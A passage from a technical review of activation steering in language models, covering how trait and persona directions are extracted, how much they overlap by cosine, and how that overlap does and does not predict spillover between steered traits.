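Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, change with each number in the activation. The null space of J contains every direction v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. For any steering vector v,

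J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector therefore leaves its first-order effect on the output unchanged. If the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone which one represents the trait.

The cosine between two trait directions can change a lot without any change in spillover. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Adding 1 to the third coordinate of both raises the cosine to 0.5, while adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other instead lowers it to −0.5. If no behaviour depends on that coordinate, spillover is the same in all three cases.

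Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They extracted a difference-in-means vector for each trait at a middle layer and added a random unit vector orthogonal to it. Classifiers then scored the outputs for 100 new prompts under the original and altered vectors. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference.

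They also compared the difference in means with the direction along which activations on the same prompts varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations even though the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions.

The experiments provide weaker support than these figures suggest. A random vector of length one may be too short to matter, since a raw difference in means can be much longer. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the random addition as long as the steering vector, it moved the next-token logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering had, so those additions were clearly not in the null space. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further, which they take as support for equivalence.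 But the replacement also removes the steering vector's own effect, so one would expect a larger change either way. The result for sentiment is ambiguous too, because two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar scores.

The experiments also do not establish how large the null space is. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat most of Llama's activation space as inert because activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. However, they used 200 prompts, which cannot reveal variation in more than 200 dimensions. Their method also measures where activations vary, not which changes the later layers ignore, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that later layers ignore the directions with little variation.

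The algebraic point still holds wherever a null space exists. Part of a trait direction may have no effect on behaviour but still affect its cosine with other directions. A high or low cosine is therefore not sufficient evidence of whether the model treats two traits as similar or separate. Cosines can still be compared within a study that extracts every direction in the same way, and they may predict spillover even if nobody knows which part of each vector represents the trait. The abstract of a workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, states that assumptions such as sparsity or consistency across layers make the direction identifiable. The full paper leaves open whether imposing constraints such as sparsity would work in practice.

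### Large pushes and high baselines

The linear approximation applies to small pushes, but steering often uses large ones. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiments, for example, each push was a third as long as the activation. The next term in the approximation is

½α² v_Aᵀ H_B v_A

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the score for B. This term quadruples when the push doubles, and it can produce spillover even if g_B · v_A is zero. It also has the same sign for positive and negative α, so if it is large enough, steering trait A up and steering it down could both increase B.

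Trait scores also change less in response to a push near the ends of their scale. If a judge's score follows a logistic curve, for example, a push that raises a score from 50 to 73 would raise a score only from 10 to 23 or from 90 to 96. Converting scores to log-odds removes this distortion if the curve is logistic, but not if the judge gives every strong answer the same top score.

Many traits score near the top of the scale before any steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* classifies a trait as natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and rises by no more than 10 points under the strongest steering. Of the 53 traits, 24 were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The natural traits included all nine related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and curiosity. Steering can still lower such traits. In gpt-oss-20b, steering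 toward humour lowered the humour score by an average of 27 points across the tested layers, the opposite of the intended effect.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, found a similar imbalance. They steered three models along eight dimensions from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, and scored the models' questionnaire answers from 0 to 100. They use Jung's framework only as a set of labels, since it is controversial in psychology. Without steering, the scores were already between 64 and 90. No score rose by more than 10.8 points, but one fell by 45. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored highest on introverted intuition when it was steered away from that dimension.

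Spillover therefore depends partly on where the off-target trait starts, which the cosine does not measure. An edit in one direction might lower a natural trait by 30 points, while an edit in the opposite direction raises it by only 3, even though the size of the overlap is the same.

### Combining traits

If the linear approximation were exact, the effects of two simultaneous edits would add up. For pushes α along v_A and β along v_C, the second-order approximation includes the interaction

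αβ v_Aᵀ H_B v_C

which is absent when either edit acts alone. The spillover of a combination can therefore differ from the sum of two separately measured spillovers.

Zai and colleagues examined whether the direction for a combination of traits is a weighted sum of the directions for the individual traits. They had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. The three models under study then played each character and answered the questionnaire. To extract the direction for a single trait, they compared activations for the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. For a pair of traits, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and extracted a joint direction in the same way. They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that brought w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ as close as possible to the joint direction, where v₁ and v₂ are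 the directions for the two traits.

The table shows the average length of what remained after the fit, for joint directions of length one.

| Directions used for the fit | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two matching dimensions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Two unrelated dimensions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

A remainder of 0.38 means the two single directions account for about 86% of the joint direction's squared length. The remainder varied a lot between pairs. On Llama, it was 0.24 for introverted intuition with extroverted thinking, and 0.65 for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition.

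These remainders could appear even in a perfectly linear model. The ten characters with the highest combined scores are usually not the ones with the highest score on either dimension, so their other characteristics could leave a remainder without any special representation of the combination. Zai and colleagues also did not test whether the fitted sum steers the model differently from the joint direction, so their result is evidence about geometry and leaves open how much the behaviour departs from additivity.

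*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* provides behavioural evidence from all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both directions applied at layer 20 and at the highest strength. It compares each trait's score with that trait's best score when steered alone. An outcome is constructive if both traits stay at 50 or above and neither falls by more than 20 points, dominant if one stays at 50 or above while the other falls by more than 20, and destructive if both fall by more than 20.

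| Outcome | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | 0.13 |
| Dominant | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | 40 | 0.24 |

Destructive pairs overlapped most on average, contrary to the idea that a positive cosine means two edits reinforce each other. Anger and evil, for instance, weakened each other. Baseline expression separated the outcomes better than overlap did. In all 40 destructive pairs, both traits were weak without steering and responded strongly to it. None of the 51 pairs with at least one natural trait was destructive.

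The destructive outcomes may partly result from too large a push. The sum of two equal-length vectors is about 12% longer when their cosine is 0.24 than when it is −0.02, so overlapping pairs disturb the activation more. The study did not test random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the size of the push.

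## How much trait directions overlap

Three studies of the Big Five personality traits seem to contradict each other on how much trait directions overlap. Feng and colleagues call their ten personality directions approximately orthogonal, and Michel Frising and Daniel Balcells describe theirs in nearly the same words in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, conclude that trait directions are "neither orthogonal nor independent". If every cosine between directions were close to zero, overlap would predict almost no spillover between traits.

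### A full table for the Big Five

Bhandari's group started with Big5-Chat, a dataset of texts labeled high or low on a Big Five trait, and extracted the directions in four steps.

1. For each trait, they ran 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait texts through the model and recorded the residual-stream activation at the last token of each text, at many layers.
2. At each layer, they standardised the activations with a mean and variance shared by both groups, subtracted the low-trait average from the high-trait average, and scaled the difference to length one.
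3. They took a weighted average of these vectors across layers, with more weight on layers that separated high from low well. This gave one direction per trait.
4. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of vectors varies most, to the five directions. For steering, they projected each direction onto the leading axes and rescaled it to length one.

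They published the cosines for all ten pairs of traits:

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.479 |

The average absolute value of these cosines is 0.39. Neuroticism points away from the other four traits, so reversing it to get emotional stability would make all ten cosines positive. Extraversion and openness overlap most, and they also correlate in people. Conscientiousness and extraversion are almost at right angles.

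Unrelated concepts tend to overlap less than this. The root-mean-square cosine, the typical size regardless of sign, is 0.42 in the table and 0.28 for the 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. The comparison is rough because the extraction methods differ. Bhandari's group does not state which model the table describes, although their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, a later paper by the group, mentions substantial overlap in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and spillover that persists after the overlap is removed.

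Averaging across layers makes the table harder to interpret. Directions change so much with depth that two traits can overlap strongly at every layer and still have a small cosine after averaging, if they get most of their weight from different layers.

The 2025 paper also describes personality as a low-rank shared subspace. In four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, the first three principal components explained 93 to 96% of the variance among the five directions. This is weaker evidence of overlap than it sounds, because PCA normally subtracts the average vector first, which leaves five directions only four dimensions in which to vary. Three components would then explain 75% of the variance even if the directions were orthogonal and equally long. The first component is more informative because it explained 50 to 56%, about twice the 25% that such directions would give.

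### Ten poles in Qwen

Feng and colleagues extracted ten directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. These directions are not all orthogonal, because the two in each pair, such as "nervous" and "calm", are strongly opposed. If the two in every pair were exactly opposite, the ten directions would span only five dimensions.

"Approximately orthogonal" can therefore apply only to the 40 pairs of traits from different dimensions, and some of those overlap a lot too. The cosine is 0.601 for "nervous" and "careless", 0.751 for "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 for "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.714 for "calm" and "careless". Feng's group attributes these values to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. They discuss these pairs because the overlaps were unexpected, so the remaining pairs may well overlap less. For instance,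 "inventive" overlaps little with "nervous" or "careless".

Their claim of independence is also based on the small side effects in their steering tests, so in their paper "orthogonal" partly describes behaviour. Other researchers have read the word as a statement about geometry. Zai and colleagues, for example, call the method "orthogonalized vector algebra", although the vectors are ordinary differences in means.

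The two sets of Big Five directions agree on some relations between traits, such as a positive one between conscientiousness and emotional stability. But in Qwen, "outgoing" overlaps strongly with "careless", which implies that extraversion opposes conscientiousness, while Bhandari's group found almost no relation between those two traits.

### Directions from fictional characters

Frising and Balcells used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had it answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character five trait scores. The model also explained each answer in character. Frising and Balcells put these explanations into new prompts, asked the model to answer ten general questions in the same manner, and recorded its activations.

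For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score s and fitted a linear regression:

s = w · a + b + ε

Here a is the averaged activation, w is the weight vector, b is a constant and ε is the error. The trait direction is w. Directions for different traits had small inner products at layer 18, and the same was true at other layers. For a given trait, the direction obtained from prompt activations was reasonably similar to the one obtained from activations in the model's answer.

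The method may make the overlaps smaller. Ten items with five possible answers each allow only 41 different scores per trait, so the regression has at most 41 data points for setting 8,192 weights. Many weight vectors fit such data perfectly, and the solution depends partly on which characters happen to share a score. Those groupings differ between traits, which probably pulls the cosines toward zero.

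Frising and Balcells also computed the directions along which activations varied most, without using the scores. These directions tended to align across traits. They were nearly orthogonal to the regression directions at the last token, and they did not steer the model reliably. The activations therefore contain a large pattern common to many traits, even though the directions that best predict the scores are nearly orthogonal to one another.

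### What effective rank can hide

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compares three sets of traits in three model families. Two come from established personality frameworks: OCEAN, another name for the Big Five, and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular personality test with four dimensions. Their directions had an effective rank of 97 to 99%, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. An ad hoc collection of traits reached 85%. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on how a framework was designed, not on the model. (It also reports that removing the overlap barely changed behaviour.)

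Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set contains. Suppose that we stack k directions of length one into a matrix. Its k singular values measure how far the set extends along k perpendicular axes. They are all 1 if the directions are orthogonal, and all but one are 0 if the directions are identical. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives proportions p₁, …, p_k, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

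effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure equals k for k orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones. Dividing it by k turns it into a percentage. A common variant uses the squares of the singular values, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines.

For two directions with a cosine of 0.3, the eigenvalues are 1.3 and 0.7. Their proportions, 0.65 and 0.35, give an effective rank of 1.91 out of 2, or 95.5%. The singular values, 1.14 and 0.84, are closer together and give 98.8%. Both percentages are close to the 100% that would indicate perfect independence, despite the overlap. The table shows some larger overlaps.

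| Set of directions | Effective rank from singular values | Effective rank from eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Two with a cosine of 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Two with a cosine of 0.6 | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Ten at right angles, except one pair with a cosine of 0.75 | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| The five in the table by Bhandari's group | 91.8% | 72.7% |

In the third row, editing one trait in the overlapping pair could cause considerable spillover to the other, but the set as a whole still scores 98% because the other 44 pairs are orthogonal.

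The workshop paper's abstract gives its percentages without a definition, so either column could apply. We can still estimate the typical overlap under each. When the cosines are small, the effective rank from eigenvalues is about

exp(−(k − 1)m / 2)

of the maximum, where m is the average squared cosine. For singular values, the exponent is a quarter as large. If the study used one direction for each of the five OCEAN traits, 97 to 99% corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.07 to 0.12 under the eigenvalue definition and 0.14 to 0.25 under the other.

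Effective rank also depends on the number of traits, which makes frameworks of different sizes hard to compare. With a typical cosine of 0.15, the formula gives an effective rank of about 96% for five traits under the eigenvalue definition, but only about 80% for twenty. If the ad hoc collection contained many more traits than OCEAN, its size could explain some of the difference between 85% and 97%.

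A well-designed framework does not guarantee orthogonal directions. Bhandari's group found an effective rank well below 97% under either definition for the Big Five, even though psychologists derived those traits through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the main dimensions along which people differ. Traits derived this way would plausibly overlap less than those on an improvised list.

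### Directions for values

Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values predicts which value directions should overlap. It arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 20 values. If the values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the directions for two values n steps apart should have a cosine of cos(18° × n).

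The direction for each value is the difference in means between two sets of answers to 200 questions, one set expressing the value and the other neutral. The average of all 20 directions was subtracted from each one before calculating cosines. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has not had instruction training, the average cosine was 0.39 higher for values in the same family than for values in opposing groups. In the instruction-tuned version, the gap was 0.26.

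The rank correlation between measured and predicted cosines was 0.46 in the base model and 0.24 in the tuned one, so the circle explains only part of the arrangement. Another extraction method, based on sparse features, raised the correlations to 0.51 and 0.33. The correlation also varied among base models of similar size. With the difference in means, it was 0.20 in Falcon-7B, 0.32 in Mistral-7B and 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B.

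Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test with six moral foundations. Psychologists divide these into one family concerned with individuals (care and equality) and another that includes loyalty, authority and purity. Cosines between directions in the same family were only about 0.10 higher than cosines between directions in different families.

These figures are not comparable with the Big Five cosines, because subtracting the average removes whatever all the directions have in common. If we scaled the five directions from Bhandari's group to length one and subtracted their average, the cosine between agreeableness and conscientiousness would fall from 0.334 to 0.01, and the cosine between agreeableness and extraversion would fall from 0.246 to −0.20. Subtracting the average makes it easier to see which values are relatively close, but steering normally uses the original direction, including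 the common part.

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared value directions without this subtraction. They trained a linear classifier for each of ten Schwartz values in Llama-2-7b-chat and used the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the value's direction. At layer 15, values in the same Schwartz group pointed in similar directions, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposing values, including security and self-direction. A component common to all ten directions could produce this pattern.

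*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides further evidence that value directions are far from orthogonal. For each of ten Schwartz values, the researchers found one direction for expressing the value spontaneously and another for expressing it when prompted, then isolated what the two share. Two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten resulting vectors, compared with 22% for ten orthogonal vectors of equal length. The vectors also clustered according to Schwartz's groups.

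### How far the reports disagree

Some of the disagreement about how much personality directions overlap is only about wording, because the groups' measurements are fairly similar. Feng's group calls its directions approximately orthogonal despite cosines as large as 0.751, while Bhandari's group rejects that description for a set whose largest cosine is 0.682.

There is also a real difference in the numbers, as the typical cosines show:

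| Directions | Root-mean-square cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions in 4,096 dimensions | 0.016 |
| OCEAN in the workshop paper, if it used eigenvalues | 0.07–0.12 |
| OCEAN in the workshop paper, if it used singular values | 0.14–0.25 |
| 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B | 0.28 |
| Big Five in the table by Bhandari's group | 0.42 |

By either definition, the OCEAN directions in the workshop paper overlap less than the 500 concepts do, and those from Bhandari's group overlap more. The low cross-talk that Frising and Balcells describe seems closer to the workshop paper's result. These OCEAN directions all represent the same five traits, so the traits alone do not determine how much the directions overlap. A developer who wants to predict spillover from cosines should therefore extract the directions from the model they plan to edit, because a published table for another model may have the wrong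 sign for some pairs.

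## How extraction method, layer and context change the measured overlap

The measured cosine between two trait directions contains error. Some of the error is random, because different questions or sampled answers would have given slightly different directions. The rest comes from researchers' choices, such as the prompt wording, the layer, and the formula that turns activations into a direction. Some of these choices can turn a positive cosine into a negative one.

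### Three methods, three directions

Every extraction method starts with two sets of activations, one from text that shows the trait and one from text that lacks it. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of steering for image models, defines the main methods with formulas that are the same for text. The difference in means is the vector between the means of the two sets. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which set an activation came from and uses those weights as the direction. PCA takes the differences between trait-showing and trait-lacking examples and finds the axis along which those differences vary most.

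The difference in means ignores the shape of the clouds. Logistic regression gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. If both clouds are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ and with averages μ⁺ and μ⁻, the best weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

PCA can miss the trait altogether because it normally starts by subtracting the average difference between the paired examples, which is what the trait changes. This leaves only the ways the pairs differ from one another. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, also offers a variant that centres each pair on its own midpoint, which keeps the average difference in the data. Since PCA finds an axis but not which end of it corresponds to the trait, *EasySteer* flips the result if trait-lacking examples score higher along it than trait-showing ones.

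Suppose that activations have two coordinates, trait A shifts their average by (1, 1), and trait B shifts it by (1, −1). Within every cloud, the first coordinate has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The same data then give four different overlaps:

| Method | Direction for A | Direction for B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
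| Difference in means after standardising | (0.89, 0.49) | (0.89, −0.49) | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | (1, 0.25) | (1, −0.25) | 0.88 |
| First principal component of the centred differences, with the sign corrected | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Standardising divides each coordinate by its spread across both sets of activations. Bhandari and colleagues did this separately for each trait, so their directions for two traits may be in slightly different units.

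Differences between methods can be much smaller in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference in means with logistic regression for two traits. For compassion, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations were harder to separate. According to the paper, when the two sets of activations overlap more, the classifier's boundary rotates to reduce errors, and its direction no longer follows the line between their centres. Directions from PCA tend to differ more, as they did in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments.

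### Random error makes overlap look smaller

Write the measured direction for trait A as the true direction plus an error, v_A + e_A, and do the same for B. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to both true directions. They therefore hardly change the dot product, but they do make both vectors longer, which lowers the cosine:

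observed cosine = true cosine × √(reliability A × reliability B)

The reliability of an estimated direction is the share of its squared length that is not error, ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²), where v is the true direction and e is the estimation error. It also equals the expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction. If the true cosine between two directions is 0.4 and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed cosine is 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.30. Psychologists call this reduction attenuation and correct for it by dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the reliabilities.

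Some steering vectors are reliable enough that attenuation is minor. *CircuitSteer* (2026) redrew the contrast examples for two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, and vectors for the same behaviour from different draws had average cosines of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. With those reliabilities, a true cosine of 0.4 between the two behaviours would be measured as 0.37. However, the draws came from the same fixed pools, so they may have shared examples.

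Reliability is lower when more than the sample of examples changes. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by having it play fictional characters, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. They used up to five characters for each end of a trait. Directions based on different pairs of characters had a median similarity of 0.595 for the same trait, compared with 0.003 for different traits. Averaging n estimates that each have reliability r gives a reliability of

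nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which is 0.88 for five pairs of characters. All the characters faced the same ten scenarios, so this figure leaves out any error from the choice of scenarios.

Bootstrapping, a popular check on whether a direction is stable, can be too lenient. It draws a new sample from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and extracts the direction again. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this 200 times for classifiers trained on 32 pairs of sentences, and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. But each new sample shares many examples with the original, so the two directions share much of the same error. For a difference in means in a high-dimensional space, even pure noise would give a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71, and a value of 0.8 would imply a reliability of only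 about 0.44. The numbers may differ for classifiers, but comparing directions from separate halves of the data would be a clearer test of stability.

### Shared error makes overlap look larger

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two directions are unrelated. If they have a cosine of c with each other, the observed cosine gains a second term:

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_A r_B) + c × √((1 − r_A)(1 − r_B))

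where r_A and r_B are the reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the second term is 0.24c. Two unrelated traits would then appear to have an overlap of 0.24 if their errors were identical. For a true cosine of 0.4, the two effects cancel when c is about 0.41. Errors could easily be that similar. If researchers subtract the same set of neutral answers from two equally large sets of trait-showing answers, the errors will have a cosine of about 0.5.

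Mistakes in prompt design are harder to detect because they recur in every sample, so the resulting directions look reliable. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports bootstrap cosines close to 1 for directions for chemical properties in a model of chemical structures, but warns that such stability is not evidence that a direction is free of confounds.

The simplest mistake in measuring overlap is to use a prompt that changes two traits at once. Suppose warmth and flattery have perpendicular directions of equal length, but the instructions for warmth also raise flattery half as much. The extracted warmth direction is then the true one plus half the flattery direction, and its cosine with flattery is 0.45 instead of 0.

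Fictional characters make this problem worse, since a character chosen for cunning has many other traits too. Geng's group used 877 characters for 385 traits, so the average character served as an example for several traits. They compared the similarities between the model's trait directions with the correlations between human ratings of the same traits across fictional characters. On a set of 220 traits, agreement was 0.64 when the prompts contained only trait words, 0.71 with only characters, and 0.78 with both. Geng and colleagues interpret the increase as better recovery of the trait structure. But they also used the human ratings to choose the characters, so part of the increase could come from traits that tend to occur together in those characters.

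Leaving out the characters also causes a problem, because the model often avoided acting out harmful traits when the prompt gave only trait words. Of 54 morally loaded scales, 18 had too few usable answers at the harmful end, compared with none when the prompt named both a character and a trait. A direction built from answers that only weakly express a harmful trait would be noisy, and it might partly represent the model's tendency to avoid such traits.

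Response style can also create overlap between all traits in a study. If every prompt meant to elicit a trait produces theatrical role-play and every neutral prompt produces a plain answer, each trait direction will include the difference between those two styles. Contrasting a trait with its opposite, as Geng's group did, mostly avoids this because both sets of responses involve role-play.

Reblitz-Richardson tested for a similar problem in six classifiers, each trained to separate sentences about one moral foundation, such as care or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. The classifiers might all have learned to detect any sentence with distinctive content, so Reblitz-Richardson built classifiers for non-moral concepts in the same way. The non-moral directions had an average cosine of 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral ones. A shared direction for distinctive content is therefore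 unlikely to explain the moral overlap, although the moral sentences could still share an emotional charge that the non-moral ones lack.

Centring, which subtracts the average of all directions from each one, is a cruder remedy. It removes shared meaning along with shared error, and its effect depends on which end of each trait counts as positive. Geng's traits are scales such as joyful–miserable, and swapping the ends reverses a direction without changing the trait. Because the order is arbitrary, components that many traits share largely cancel in the average, which was only 6.8% as long as a typical direction. Centring therefore barely changed the agreement with human ratings. The arbitrary order also explains why the average cosine was only 0.003 even though the directions overlap a great deal. If they are equally long, the spread of variance across their principal components implies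 a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.44, close to the 0.42 for the Big Five in Bhandari's table.

### Which tokens and which layer

Activations differ from token to token, so an extraction method has to specify which tokens to use. *Persona Matters* (2026) defines three common options: the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. The response average is affected by what the model wrote, including the response's length and vocabulary. The last prompt token reflects the model's state just before it answers.

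Frising and Balcells compared all three in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. The directions of greatest variance from different positions were nearly at right angles to each other, but the regression directions were not. When the model had to choose statements that described it, steering with the prompt average worked most reliably, while the response average gave more gradual but less reliable changes. A study that averages over responses may therefore find different overlaps from one that uses the last token, as Bhandari's group did, even in the same model.

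The layer can matter more. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the cosines between directions for five conversational tones at different layers. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and "casual" and "empathetic" had one of 0.46. Across layers and models, the same pair could go from nearly perpendicular to strongly opposed, and some pairs changed from aligned to opposed. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that choosing a different layer for steering changes the pattern of interference but does not avoid it. A forecast of spillover from steering at layer 14 should therefore start with cosines from layer 14.

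In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) located where persona directions form. They extracted directions for six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate, before and after each part of every layer. In the residual stream, each direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at one attention layer, and then stayed nearly constant through the final layer. This turn occurred at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

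Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, and the same three heads in the layer contributed most for all six personas. When Izawa's group switched off the leading heads at layer 20 of Qwen and then those in two nearby layers, the personas weakened sharply, but switching off random heads did not have this effect. Steering only the three heads also worked better in most tests than the usual method of steering the residual stream after the layer. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score achievable with coherent text was 60.7 when steering the heads and 17.8 when steering the residual stream.

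This suggests measuring overlap after the turn, where the direction has settled. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other results also point to layer 20. Feng's group found that steering worked best there, and in Geng's study, agreement with human ratings peaked there under all three kinds of prompt. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) likewise finds large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers, although the turn in Llama comes earlier. The rule may not extend to other models, since the persona directions in Gemma-3-12B turned sharply several times.

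Measuring at the three heads could pick up less unrelated content, because the residual stream collects the output of everything before it. It would also raise the overlap expected by chance. Each head in Qwen2.5-7B handles 128 dimensions, so three heads can write to at most 384 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. The standard deviation of the cosine between random directions is 0.017 in the full stream and 0.05 in 384 dimensions. Izawa and colleagues compare each persona with itself across layers rather than with other personas, so their results don't show whether traits overlap less at the heads than in the stream.

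Some researchers combine layers instead of choosing one. Averaging the directions, as Bhandari's group did, mixes in comparisons between different layers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) avoids this by joining the vectors from all layers except the last end to end and computing a single cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ_l ‖a_l‖ ‖b_l‖ cos(a_l, b_l) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a_l and b_l are the two traits' vectors at layer l, and a and b are those vectors joined across layers. Each layer is compared only with itself, but layers with longer vectors count for more. The paper also compares the change that a prompt for one trait induces with a separately learned direction that promotes the answer for another. The measured overlap can therefore depend on which trait comes first, as spillover does.

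### The same trait in another context

The text used to extract a direction can change it greatly, even when the model, layer and formula stay fixed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used three kinds of text to extract an "evil" direction from OLMo-3-7B, an open model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One described a character called Alex and asked what he would do, another gave Alex lines in a dialogue, and the third was a story. The cosine between any two of the resulting directions was below 0.5, and the pattern recurred in another model, Apertus-8B. All three directions still steered the model toward evil, but with different emphases. For example, sadism became very rare with the dialogue direction.

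Noise may explain part of the gap, because the judge accepted 72% of the answer pairs from descriptions but 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. The choice of judge mattered far less, since the directions for all four personas in the study had cosines of at least 0.93 with the originals when another language model filtered the answers.

The source of the examples matters more in some models than in others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-in-means vectors, called contrastive and synthetic, for the same setting. Their cosine was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

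Trait directions also depend on the persona the model has adopted. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, notes that researchers usually extract these directions from the default assistant. It extracted them again under personas induced by prompts and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different representation in each persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in behaviour under steering and in how well probes detected the traits, so extraction noise alone is unlikely to explain them.

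The paper cautions that probes and steering directions may work less well as a model moves away from the assistant persona. Forecasts of spillover may become less accurate for the same reason. The cosines between trait directions would stay the same if all the directions rotated together, but that seems unlikely in general. In one study of political personas, changing the system prompt even reversed the cosines between axes.

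Some directions depend less on context. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction that still tracks which tasks a model prefers when prompts and situations change those preferences. A single direction can remain useful across personas even if extracting it separately for each persona would give a somewhat different vector.

Trait directions also change during training. Moskvoretskii's group followed four personas through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3's pretraining. They could extract persona directions after 0.22% of pretraining, but these had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. Some of the initial gap could be attenuation from noise, since early models produce few coherent answers to average.

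Directions extracted early in training generally still steered the fully trained model toward their traits. A direction can therefore keep its main effect while turning far enough to change its overlap with other traits. These overlaps seem to change unevenly, since the "evil" and "impolite" personas moved in parallel while "sycophantic" stayed close to where it began.

### What studies should report

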